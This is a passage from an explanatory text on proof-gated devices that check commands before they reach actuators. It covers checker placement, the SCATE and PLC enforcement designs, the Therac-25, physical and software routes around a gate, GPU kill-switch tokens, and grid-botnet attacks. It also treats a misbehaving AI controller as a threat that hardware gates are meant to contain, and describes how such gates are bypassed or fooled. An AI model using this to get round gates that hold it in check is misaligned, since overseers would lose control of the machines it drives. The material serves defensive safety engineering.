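Designers build overrides on purpose, but most machines also have routes to the actuator that nobody thinks of as overrides. The cart's motor might accept commands from a technician's laptop plugged into a maintenance port, from a test panel on the wall, or from an old controller that the installers never disconnected. If one of these routes bypasses the checker, an intruder who finds it can command the motor without a certificate.

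In computer security, the requirement that rules out such routes is called complete mediation, a term Saltzer and Schroeder used in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A course page, *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, quotes their wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority". In a proof-gated device, every route to the actuator must pass through the checker, including those used during start-up, maintenance and fault recovery. Updating the checker's software also counts as a route, because anyone who can rewrite the checker can make it accept anything.

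In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These are separate computers that shut the plant down when something goes wrong. A physical key switch could block anyone from reprogramming them, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes.

### From the plan to the mechanism

Suppose the cart carries drums of acid to a loading bay. Planning software decides which drum goes where, and the controller turns the plan into acceleration commands. A network cable carries the commands to the motor drive, which converts them into electric current. The transistors at the drive's output, called the power stage, switch the current to the motor that turns the wheels. A designer could put the check at any of these points.

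| Place of the check | Information available there | What an attacker can still use behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | The load, the destination and the reason for the trip | The controller, the network and the drive |
| Controller | The route, position and speed | The network and the drive |
| Network | Single commands, and position if the checker has its own sensors | The last stretch of cable and the drive |
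| Motor drive | The requested current and the motor's speed | The power stage and the motor cables |
| Power stage | The current flowing to the motor | The motor's terminals |
| Mechanism | Position, speed or force at one point | The cart, its load and the rail |

A check in the planning software can enforce a rule such as "never take acid to the bay where the bleach is stored", but malware in the controller can ignore the approved plan and drive the cart to the bleach anyway. The drive can't enforce that rule, because the commands for a trip with acid may be identical to those for a trip with water.

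At the other end of the chain, a switch on the rail could cut the motor's power and apply the brakes whenever the cart passes 9.4 meters. If the brakes work at once, a cart moving at 2 m/s stops at 9.9 meters, even if an intruder controls every computer upstream. But the switch doesn't measure speed, so a cart moving faster than about 2.2 m/s would still hit the wall. A cart moving at 0.5 m/s needs only 3 centimeters to stop, yet the switch would prevent it from reaching a loading bay at 9.8 meters.

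Checks placed early can therefore enforce more meaningful rules, but they are easier to avoid than checks placed late. Certificates reduce this conflict. The controller can send the relevant facts and reasoning with each command, so a checker beside the drive doesn't have to plan the trip or know all the circumstances in advance. For the acid, the controller could send a signed statement of what the drum contains and a proof that the route stays away from the bleach. The checker would still need the rule, the map, a trustworthy position and an honest signer.

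Commands also change form on the way. A drive may switch its transistors 10,000 times a second, so a command lasting 0.1 seconds becomes about 1,000 pulses. A checker in front of the drive relies on the drive to produce the right pulses. A checker behind it would have to calculate the motion those pulses produce, which is much harder to certify.

Designers can avoid this choice by checking the full certificate in front of the drive and a simple limit behind it. Many industrial drives already have an input called "safe torque off", which stops the transistors from powering the motor. A proof gate could control that input so the motor gets power only while an accepted certificate is valid. The cart would also need brakes that engage when the power goes off, because otherwise it would roll.

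### A checker inside the processor

The rover described in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* runs its checker on the same processor as its controller. The design, SCATE, uses TrustZone, a protected mode of ARM processors whose memory ordinary software cannot access. The checker applies fixed rules, such as limits on wheel speed.

On the Raspberry Pi used in the experiments, each switch into the protected mode took about 66 milliseconds. The rover's control program runs every 200 milliseconds and issues four commands, but checking all four made each run take 261 milliseconds. SCATE therefore checks only two of the four in each run. It picks them at random, with probabilities calculated from a model of a game between the designer and an attacker, so that the attacker can't predict which commands will go unchecked.

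The researchers tested this on the rover, a drone's flight controller, a robot arm and a syringe pump. They planted an attack that the rules covered in each one and ran 1,000 trials. On average, SCATE detected the attack one to three runs of the control program later than checking everything would have. On the syringe pump, the attack injected extra fluid, and SCATE's average delay was two runs, or 0.6 seconds. About 1% of the delays there were longer than eight runs, or 2.4 seconds.

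They argue that physical inertia makes such delays tolerable, since a drone doesn't drop to the ground the instant its propellers stop. This is true of some machines, but for the cart at 9.3 meters, one bad command is enough to make a crash unavoidable. If its device checked a random half of the commands, a malicious controller would have an even chance of getting that command through.

SCATE also falls short of complete mediation because the unchecked commands go straight from the ordinary software to the motors, so the checker doesn't have sole control of the motors. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can still send false commands in place of the unchecked ones. It suggests either routing every command through the protected mode or collecting several commands and switching once. The second idea looks especially promising because four switches of 66 milliseconds account for nearly all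 of the 261 milliseconds. A single switch for all four commands would leave plenty of time to check each one. On a smaller processor that didn't run Linux, a switch took only 2 milliseconds.

### A separate board beside the controller

The safest place for a checker is on hardware that the controller can't reprogram. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, built such a system for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. In each short cycle, a PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and sends out commands. Someone with network or USB access can often change that program.

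Lanotte and colleagues put a separate circuit board between each PLC and the equipment. The boards carry field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic an engineer can configure for one task. Each board passes the sensor readings to its PLC, waits for the cycle to end and then examines the commands. It can block a command, and it can issue its own when the PLC fails to act. Some earlier devices for PLCs could also send safe commands of their own, but others, such as a design called C², could only block the PLC's commands.

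Lanotte and colleagues argue that this does more than move the problem from the PLC to the board, because the board has a much smaller job. It has no internet or USB connection and enforces a few rules based on the physics of the plant, so engineers can upgrade the PLC without changing the board. The researchers proved that the boards never alter a correct run and that their output always satisfies the rules.

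The test plant was a simulated water-treatment system with three tanks, controlled by three real PLCs and guarded by three boards. In the first of five attacks, malware on the first PLC lay dormant for 500 seconds and then stopped the PLC from closing the valve that feeds the second tank. The rule on that PLC's board required only that the pumps filling the first tank stay off when that tank is full. The board enforced this rule correctly, but the second tank overflowed because the rule didn't cover the valve.

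The researchers then added a requirement that the first PLC close the valve in the same cycle as any request to close it. With the new rule, the board sent the missing command and the tank didn't overflow. In the second attack, malware on the second PLC subtracted 30 from the water level, so the PLC never requested the closure. Its board received the true level and sent the request instead. The other attacks were meant to wear out the valve by opening and closing it rapidly, or to run a pump while its tank was empty, and the boards stopped these too.

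The boards used 5% of their chips' capacity for rules that span 1,000 cycles and 13% for rules that span 10,000. They ran at 1 megahertz, at least 1,000 times the PLCs' cycle rate, so they added almost no delay. These results assume that the attacker can't touch the boards, change their configuration or tamper with the sensors. The last assumption matters most, because a compromised sensor would give the board the same false water level as the PLC. Real plants are also noisier than the simulation, and Lanotte and colleagues warn that noise could lead the boards to "correct" a healthy controller.

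The boards apply fixed rules, so they are runtime filters, like SCATE's checker. But similar hardware could probably implement a proof gate. FPGAs can run at 100 megahertz or more. At that speed, with one multiplication per clock tick, checking the robot arm's linear certificate would take 0.25 milliseconds, which fits within a PLC cycle of 1 to 10 milliseconds.

A third device puts the check in roughly the same position for robots. *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a prototype called Sentinel, a small piece of hardware between the controller and the actuator. According to the post, Sentinel limits speed, acceleration, force and position regardless of what the upstream software requests. It doesn't require a proof, and the post gives no test results. The author considers the hardware unremarkable and is more interested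 in a shared set of tests that other laboratories could repeat, including malformed messages and attempts to jam the device. Such tests would be useful for proof gates too, since a proof about a checker's logic doesn't show how the finished device behaves when flooded with malformed messages.

### The Therac-25

A manufacturer that trusts its checker may be tempted to save money by removing the older protection behind it. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows the danger of this. It could treat patients with an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a rotating turntable put the target or other equipment in the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it could hit the patient directly.

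The Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that blocked unsafe settings. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Clinics installed eleven Therac-25s, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. Some of them died.

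Investigators later found a related software fault in the Therac-20, but it had injured nobody because that machine still had its interlocks. The comparison is close to a natural experiment on the value of an independent last barrier, although the machines also differed in other ways.

AECL analyzed the safety of the Therac-25 in 1983 but left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining the figure. The machine also couldn't detect the overdoses, because the intense beam overwhelmed its radiation sensors, which then showed a low dose.

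The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone couldn't ensure safety and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. The circuit doesn't use the patient's prescription or the operator's intentions, so it can't detect a moderate dose that is wrong for the patient. But it can stop an extreme overdose, whichever part of the software caused it. The FDA still asked AECL to describe the "software portion" of the new shutdown. This mattered because a hardware barrier that depends on the same software isn't independent.

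Leveson and Turner advise engineers "not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control". The same advice applies to adding a proof checker. The interlock is still needed in case a premise of the proof is false, even though it might look redundant once the checker has accepted a proof that the dangerous state can't occur. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reported that manufacturers still often replace hardware backups with software, or put the remaining ones under software control.

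### Going around the gate

Someone who can touch the machine has more ways to bypass the check than someone who can only send it messages. They can replace the drive with one that has no checker, or connect the motor directly to a power supply, which turns it without a certificate. They can also push the cart by hand or with a forklift.

Other changes leave the gate working but make its proofs wrong. If someone doubles the weight of the loaded cart and the brakes deliver the same force, the cart slows at 2 m/s² instead of 4 and needs twice the distance to stop. A certificate that a robot arm's hand touches people only gently is of little use after someone swaps its soft gripper for a knife. A cutting speed that is safe for an aluminum workpiece can shatter the tool on hard steel. The device can guard against some of these changes by weighing its load or reading an identification chip in the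 tool, but these measurements can be wrong or faked.

An attacker has to replace only the parts behind the check, so a bypass costs roughly as much as those parts. In the cart, the only such part is a standard motor drive that anyone can buy online. In a machine that makes advanced computer chips, the parts are so specialized that very few organizations could replace them. Putting the checker inside the motor's housing would make a bypass a little more expensive, but a determined owner could still install a different motor.

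### Detecting tampering

Tegmark and Omohundro want sensitive devices to detect physical attacks and respond to them. A device might measure temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would specify when it warns other devices on its network and when it deletes sensitive information. They would like proofs that the device detects every physically possible attack, a research goal that engineers cannot yet meet.

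The best-established response to a break-in is to erase the device's cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest destroying dangerous chemicals or biological materials, and building fuses into sensors and actuators so that the device can disable its own hardware. They accept that someone with enough energy can probably destroy any device, but they aim to keep an attacker from taking it over, which makes a physical attack less rewarding.

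Erasing keys works well when the attacker wants the keys or needs them to use the hardware. In a processor that runs only programs approved by its built-in checker, a thief can't easily separate the checker from the computing circuits, because they are on the same chip. Erasing keys works less well for a motor, which turns without one. It disables the drive that holds the keys, but the attacker was going to replace the drive anyway. A fuse inside the motor would be more effective, but the motor would have to be replaced after each false alarm.

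Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that self-disabling hardware "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector". An attacker could stop a factory without defeating its gates, by shaking or heating the machines until they disable themselves. Unlike a loss of certificates, the damage would remain after the attacker left. Accidents could have the same effect. If a company has 10,000 devices and each raises a false alarm once a century, it loses about 100 devices a year.

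The response also has to be safe when it happens. A drone that burns out its motor electronics in flight will fall on whatever is below. Lighter responses avoid most of these problems. The device could complete its normal fallback, lock its brakes and stay still until a technician has inspected it. This protects less well against a thief with plenty of time, but it is enough for a machine whose owner will send a technician.

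### Owners who want the gate and owners who don't

SCATE and the boards of Lanotte and colleagues assume that attackers have no physical access. This is reasonable for an owner such as a water company, which wants its valves to stay safe and can lock the cabinets, seal the cables, inspect the boards and investigate alarms. Its likely attackers are remote intruders or an AI controller that has gone wrong, and neither can rewire the plant without help.

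The company's own staff may still bypass the gate for convenience. The Sentinel paper asks whether needless stops would encourage this, and experience in factories suggests they would. In a 2006 report, German accident insurers estimated that more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed at least some of the time. A gate that refuses many safe commands is therefore less secure as well as less useful.

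The situation is different when the gate is meant to restrict the device's owner. In the European Union, for example, electric bicycle motors must stop helping at 25 km/h, but riders can buy kits that feed the controller a false speed. If the kit halves the reading, the motor keeps helping up to 50 km/h. Riders can install the kit at home, with no time pressure and little risk of discovery. The owner of a 3D printer under the New York or California law would be in a similar position.

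A gate mainly stops casual or impulsive misuse by such owners. Where a single determined owner could do great harm, as with a DNA synthesizer, the gate also needs outside measures such as licensing, inspection and control over who can buy the parts.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a stronger measure for GPUs, which would stop working without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator could then shut down a hostile owner's processor without entering the building. The idea suits processors because the check and the computation can share a chip, but it depends on nobody having tampered with the chip at the factory. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a demonstrated attack in which a tiny hidden capacitor, charged by a rarely used instruction, opens a back door. Cutting off the tokens to a cart, drone or printer would disable only its original electronics, which the owner could replace with ordinary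 ones.

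## Harm from combining actions that were each certified

Even if nobody bypasses a gate, machines can together cause harm that none of them causes alone. Suppose a street has 1,000 electric heaters, and each one turns on only with a certificate that it will draw at most 2 kilowatts. The cable that supplies the street is rated for 1.5 megawatts. On a cold evening, every heater runs at full power and together they overload the cable by drawing 2 megawatts, although every certificate is true.

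In the simplest case, certified actions together exceed a shared limit. Machines can also interfere with each other. For example, two carts on one rail may each be certified to stop before the end wall, yet hit each other. Steps that are harmless individually can also add up to harm, as when someone prints the parts of a gun separately.

### Sharing the feeder

The owner of the feeder could give each heater a fixed share, here 1.5 kilowatts, as with two heaters on one household circuit. But if only 600 households are at home, their heaters can draw at most 0.9 megawatts in total under this rule, although the feeder could supply the 1.2 megawatts needed to run all 600 at full power.

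The alternative is a shared budget, managed by a small computer at the substation called the coordinator. It grants 2-kilowatt permits until 750 are in use, and a heater can turn on only with a current permit. The heaters can then use the feeder's full capacity, but each one needs a working connection, and the coordinator's count has to be right. If the count is 1,498 kilowatts and two heaters request permits at the same moment, the coordinator might approve both before updating the count. Each approval would look correct, but the total would reach 1,502 kilowatts, over the limit of 1,500.

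Permits also need to expire. When a heater loses its connection, the coordinator can't detect whether it is still running. If permits last 10 minutes, a disconnected heater has to switch itself off when its permit ends, and the coordinator waits until then before giving its 2 kilowatts to another house.

Combining the two methods avoids the worst drawbacks of each. Every heater may draw 1 kilowatt without a permit, which reserves 1 megawatt in total, and the coordinator hands out the remaining 0.5 megawatts as 500 permits for an extra kilowatt each. If the coordinator fails, each house still has half its heat.

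Ovens and car chargers use the same feeder, and they may have no gate. Ciliberto and colleagues consider a similar problem with a bank account from which other people can withdraw money. They keep enough in reserve to cover every withdrawal that the account's shared limit permits. Likewise, if the other appliances can draw up to 0.3 megawatts, the heaters' budget falls to 1.2 megawatts. This works only if something actually limits the other appliances.

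### Many appliances switching at once

Demand that changes too suddenly can also harm a power grid. Generators have to match demand continuously, and the grid's frequency drops when demand exceeds supply.

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who controls many internet-connected air conditioners and heaters and switches them at the same time. On models of real power grids, the attacks caused local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. They could also raise the cost of running the grid, to the benefit of a few utilities. The idea also applies to other devices. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) mentions earlier research on how remotely activated processors, hard disks and printers could affect the frequency of the European grid.

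Later studies disagreed about the danger. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) modeled a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. According to *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), Huang's team argued that the first study had left out the grid's existing protections, such as automatically disconnecting some customers when the frequency falls, and expected no widespread blackouts once these were included. Shekari's team agreed that the protections usually cope with crude attacks. But in their simulations, an attacker who knew the state of the grid and chose the time and place succeeded far more often, with fewer devices. They also found that changing how utilities disconnect customers would make such attacks less successful.

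*Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) still treats these attacks as a serious risk. All of this evidence comes from simulations, whose results depend heavily on which protections the model includes and how much the attacker knows.

An appliance in these attacks only turns on and off, as it does in normal use. A gate that checked each appliance's power draw would therefore accept every command. The gate would help more if it also made each heater wait a random time of up to 10 minutes before turning on. If 750 heaters received the command at once, demand would then rise by about 150 kilowatts a minute instead of jumping by 1.5 megawatts. The gate has to set the delay itself, because a compromised controller would always set it to zero.

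Fallbacks that are safe individually can also cause harm together. If a million heaters lost their permits at the same moment and switched off, demand would drop by 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. The sudden drop could disturb the grid, much as San Francisco's robotaxis blocked streets by all waiting at once. Permits should therefore expire at different times.

Grid operators can also protect themselves without trusting any appliance. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* presents two algorithms that set generator output so that no attack of this type immediately overloads a line. For lines that can tolerate a short overload, it gives methods for verifying in advance that operators could clear the overload quickly.

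### What each cart assumes about the other

Suppose two carts are driving toward each other at 2 m/s on the same rail, 1.3 meters apart. Each needs 0.5 meters to stop if it brakes immediately. Both controllers request an acceleration of 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. A cart that accelerates this way and then brakes travels 0.756 meters before it stops.

The end walls are several meters away, so each controller can prove that its cart won't hit a wall. Each controller might also account for the other cart in its proof by assuming that it brakes now. The two carts then need 0.756 + 0.5 = 1.256 meters, which fits into the gap. But when both carts accelerate, they need 1.512 meters, and they collide. Both proofs are valid, but each relies on an assumption that the other cart violated.

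Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to prevent this. Each machine's guarantee holds as long as its assumptions about the other machines are true. Before combining the machines, someone checks that every assumption follows from the other machines' guarantees. Here the check fails, because neither cart guarantees that it will brake.

One repair is to draw a line halfway between the carts, 0.65 meters from each. Each cart must stay on its own side, and its proofs may assume that the other cart does the same. Both gates then block accelerating, which takes 0.756 meters, but allow braking, which takes 0.5 meters. The following-distance rules for self-driving cars work the same way, since each car that obeys them makes its neighbors' assumptions true.

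The line wastes space, just as fixed shares waste electricity. If one cart is parked at the far end, the other still can't cross the middle. The carts can agree to move the line, but the parked cart must first commit to staying in a smaller area, and the other may enter the freed space only after receiving that commitment. Otherwise both carts could have permission to use the same piece of rail.

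### Circular assumptions

A cart can't promise unconditionally to stay on its side, because the other cart could push it across the line. The two guarantees might therefore read:

- The left cart stays on the left if the right cart stays on the right.
- The right cart stays on the right if the left cart stays on the left.

Each cart is guaranteed to stay on its side of the line if the other cart does. Together, these guarantees don't ensure that both carts stay on their own sides, even though each supplies what the other assumes. If both carts cross the line, the "if" part of each guarantee is false, so neither guarantee is broken.

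Adding time to the guarantees solves the problem. The left cart is now guaranteed to stay on its own side through the next step if the right cart has stayed on its side up to the present step. The right cart has the matching guarantee. If both start on the correct sides, both are still there after the first step, and therefore after the second, and so on. Crossing together would now break both guarantees, because each cart would have stayed on its side until then.

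The same repair doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each cart is guaranteed to back up once the other has backed up, both can stay still forever without violating either guarantee.

Ciliberto and colleagues combine guarantees in a simpler setting, where a payment tool and a booking tool can each come with their own proofs. A contract can reuse both sets of proofs after someone has checked that running one tool never causes changes that the other's proofs rule out. This check can fail in subtle ways. For example, after a cancellation, a register entry meaning "the hotel issued a confirmation" stays true, but an entry meaning "the room is still held" becomes false even though the register has not changed.

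The framework can also enforce one budget across two payment providers by keeping the charges at each within a recorded limit, with the two limits adding up to no more than the budget. But the paper covers only one agent under one contract, and it leaves several agents with shared resources to a second paper. Its theorem about combining tools also requires each tool to have a separate part of the state. Two independently gated carts on one rail don't meet that condition, because each cart's safety depends on the other's position.

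Robotics research has come closer to that case. In 2025 Songyuan Zhang and colleagues published GCBF+, a method for groups of robots that observe only their surroundings. Each robot uses the positions of nearby robots and obstacles to compute a control barrier function, the kind of formula that measures how much room a machine has left. They proved that a single function can keep a group of any size safe, and tested the method on small drones and in simulations with up to 1,024 robots. Roboticists call such a function a certificate, but a robot doesn't send it along with a command. A neural network learns the function from examples, so the theorem applies only if the learned function satisfies the required inequality, which the tests support but don't prove.

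### Checking a sequence of messages

Some actions are dangerous only at the wrong point in a sequence. A steel mill, for example, has to shut down a blast furnace in a particular order, and in 2014 intruders at a German mill caused severe damage by violating that order. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (Amorim, Kann and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for preventing attacks in which each command looks harmless on its own.

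One example is the storage rack of a Fischertechnik model factory, which has nine bays that each hold one item. An operator asks to store an item when the rack is full. The request is harmless, since the controller can refuse it. But an intruder has taken over the controller and orders the hardware to store the item anyway, so the new item collides with one already there.

Engineers first describe every message and its effects in F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. A message that would cause harm leads to a state called "Wrong". Examples are storing an item in a full rack and storing a blue item when the operator asked for a red one. The engineers then write a protocol that specifies which messages may come next in each situation, and prove that a system that obeys it never reaches "Wrong" from any valid state.

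The second part is a proxy, a program that sits between the controller and the hardware. It compares each series of messages with the protocol and triggers a safe fallback if they don't match. It doesn't need the full history, because the contents of the rack reflect everything that matters about earlier storage and retrieval. The proxy needs to record only the current request and the contents of the nine bays, which take 18 bits because each bay has four possible contents.

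Like the ModelPlex monitors, the proxy is a runtime filter with a proved rule, so nobody has to verify the controller. To show how much effort verification can take, Amorim and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,000 lines that took 20 person-years to verify. Their method still requires trust in the operating system, the hardware and its drivers, the messaging software and the proxy. It also requires an accurate record of the bays. If a worker puts an item into the rack by hand, the proxy could approve a command that causes a collision.

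The researchers measured the proxy's speed on a software version of the rack, using only messages that obeyed the protocol. The average delay rose 31%, from 0.145 to 0.190 milliseconds. The system handled about 145,000 messages in 30 seconds instead of 191,000. The researchers call this a 32% reduction, but by their figures it is 24%. They report that the proxy found forbidden messages, but give no detection rates.

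Amorim and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy, like a proof gate, needs a safe fallback and can't keep a compromised controller from halting all useful work. They also don't guarantee timing, so commands that must arrive at precise intervals have to stay inside the hardware drivers.

The state in a proof-gated device's model has to include whatever could make a later step dangerous. The same "store" command, for example, is safe only if a bay is free. If the gate's model includes the bays, a certificate for a single command also accounts for the effects of the commands before it.

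That solution isn't available when the steps take place on machines with different owners. If someone prints one gun part at home and another at a library, neither printer has a record of both.

### Networks of provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro propose connecting the gates in a network of provable contracts that would protect every sensitive device, such as a DNA synthesizer or a military drone. They expect networked devices to detect intruders and survive attacks better than isolated ones.

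They also propose "provable meta-contracts", rules for creating or changing other contracts. A meta-contract might specify how people vote on an update, or require every contract in a city to comply with local law. On the street with 1,000 heaters, a meta-contract could forbid any change that makes the permits add up to more than 1.5 megawatts, even if every household votes for it.

Each household on the street gains from turning its heater up, while all of them suffer in an outage. Tegmark and Omohundro call situations like this social dilemmas. They think such networks could eliminate these dilemmas completely through contracts that "expose each participant to the externalities caused by their actions", meaning the harm those actions do to others. The feeder's contract could, for example, charge more for electricity as the total approaches the limit. The higher price would probably persuade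 many households to use less, but it wouldn't guarantee that the total stays under the limit on a night cold enough that everyone is willing to pay, so a safety claim still needs the limit on permits.

Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open challenges includes building a formal model of a network of provable contracts and proving that the network resists physical and software attacks. They want to extend John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, which assumed random failures, to cover deliberate attacks.

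Agreements between machines can harm people who aren't party to them. Competing companies could, for example, use proof-gated agents to enforce a price-fixing agreement, and every proof would be correct. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that reliable commitments could sustain harmful coordination or make threats more credible. They suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts, but recognize that proofs can't settle which agreements a society should permit.

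### Central coordination, failures and privacy

A coordinator is a single point of failure. Someone who disables the feeder's coordinator can cut the heating, and someone who takes it over can issue 1,000 permits and overload the cable. The damage is easy to limit on one street. The guaranteed kilowatt keeps the houses partly heated when the coordinator is down. A circuit breaker on the feeder measures the total current, so it protects the cable even if every permit is fraudulent, but the whole street loses power when it trips.

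The danger grows with the number of devices that depend on one coordinator. If GPUs needed a steady supply of tokens to run, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, an attacker who disabled the issuer could shut down every AI system that relied on it. In their scheme, a regulator could issue tokens to approved projects, which would distribute them to their own hardware, but all of that hardware would still depend on the regulator.

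Coordination also reveals what people do. A record of permits shows when each household is at home. For sums, cryptography can hide most of this. Suppose three heaters draw 2, 0 and 1 kilowatts, and the households have agreed on secret random numbers that add up to zero, such as 5, −8 and 3. They report 7, −8 and 4. The coordinator learns that the total is 3 kilowatts but not who is using them. (A real system would draw the random numbers from an enormous range.)

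The coordinator also can't tell whether a household has lied about its number. Each report would therefore need a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the hidden number matches a signed meter reading between 0 and 2 kilowatts without revealing the reading. The proof would not show that the meter measured correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro mention zero-knowledge proofs as a way to guarantee what information a system reveals and under which circumstances.

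Machines that might collide have less need for a central monitor, because two carts can exchange positions directly and a cart on another rail doesn't need to know them. The warehouse has a central proxy, but it belongs to one company and monitors only that company's machines. Amorim and colleagues attribute part of the delay to sending all messages through this one proxy, and hope to replace it with a distributed system.

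Central coordination is hardest to justify for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous when combined. To connect a part printed at home with one printed at a library, a system would need access to what everyone prints. It would also have to recognize dangerous combinations among millions of ordinary objects. Hiding the data cryptographically is much harder when the system has to analyze shapes and how they fit together than when it only has to add numbers.

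Governments already deal with a similar problem when regulating chemicals that can be used to make explosives. The European Union restricts the most dangerous ones and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Investigators can then connect purchases from different shops without a central record of all purchases. Printers could follow the same model for a few especially dangerous components. However, a buyer who behaves normally in each shop might go unnoticed, and so might someone who prints one of the parts on an older machine with no gate.
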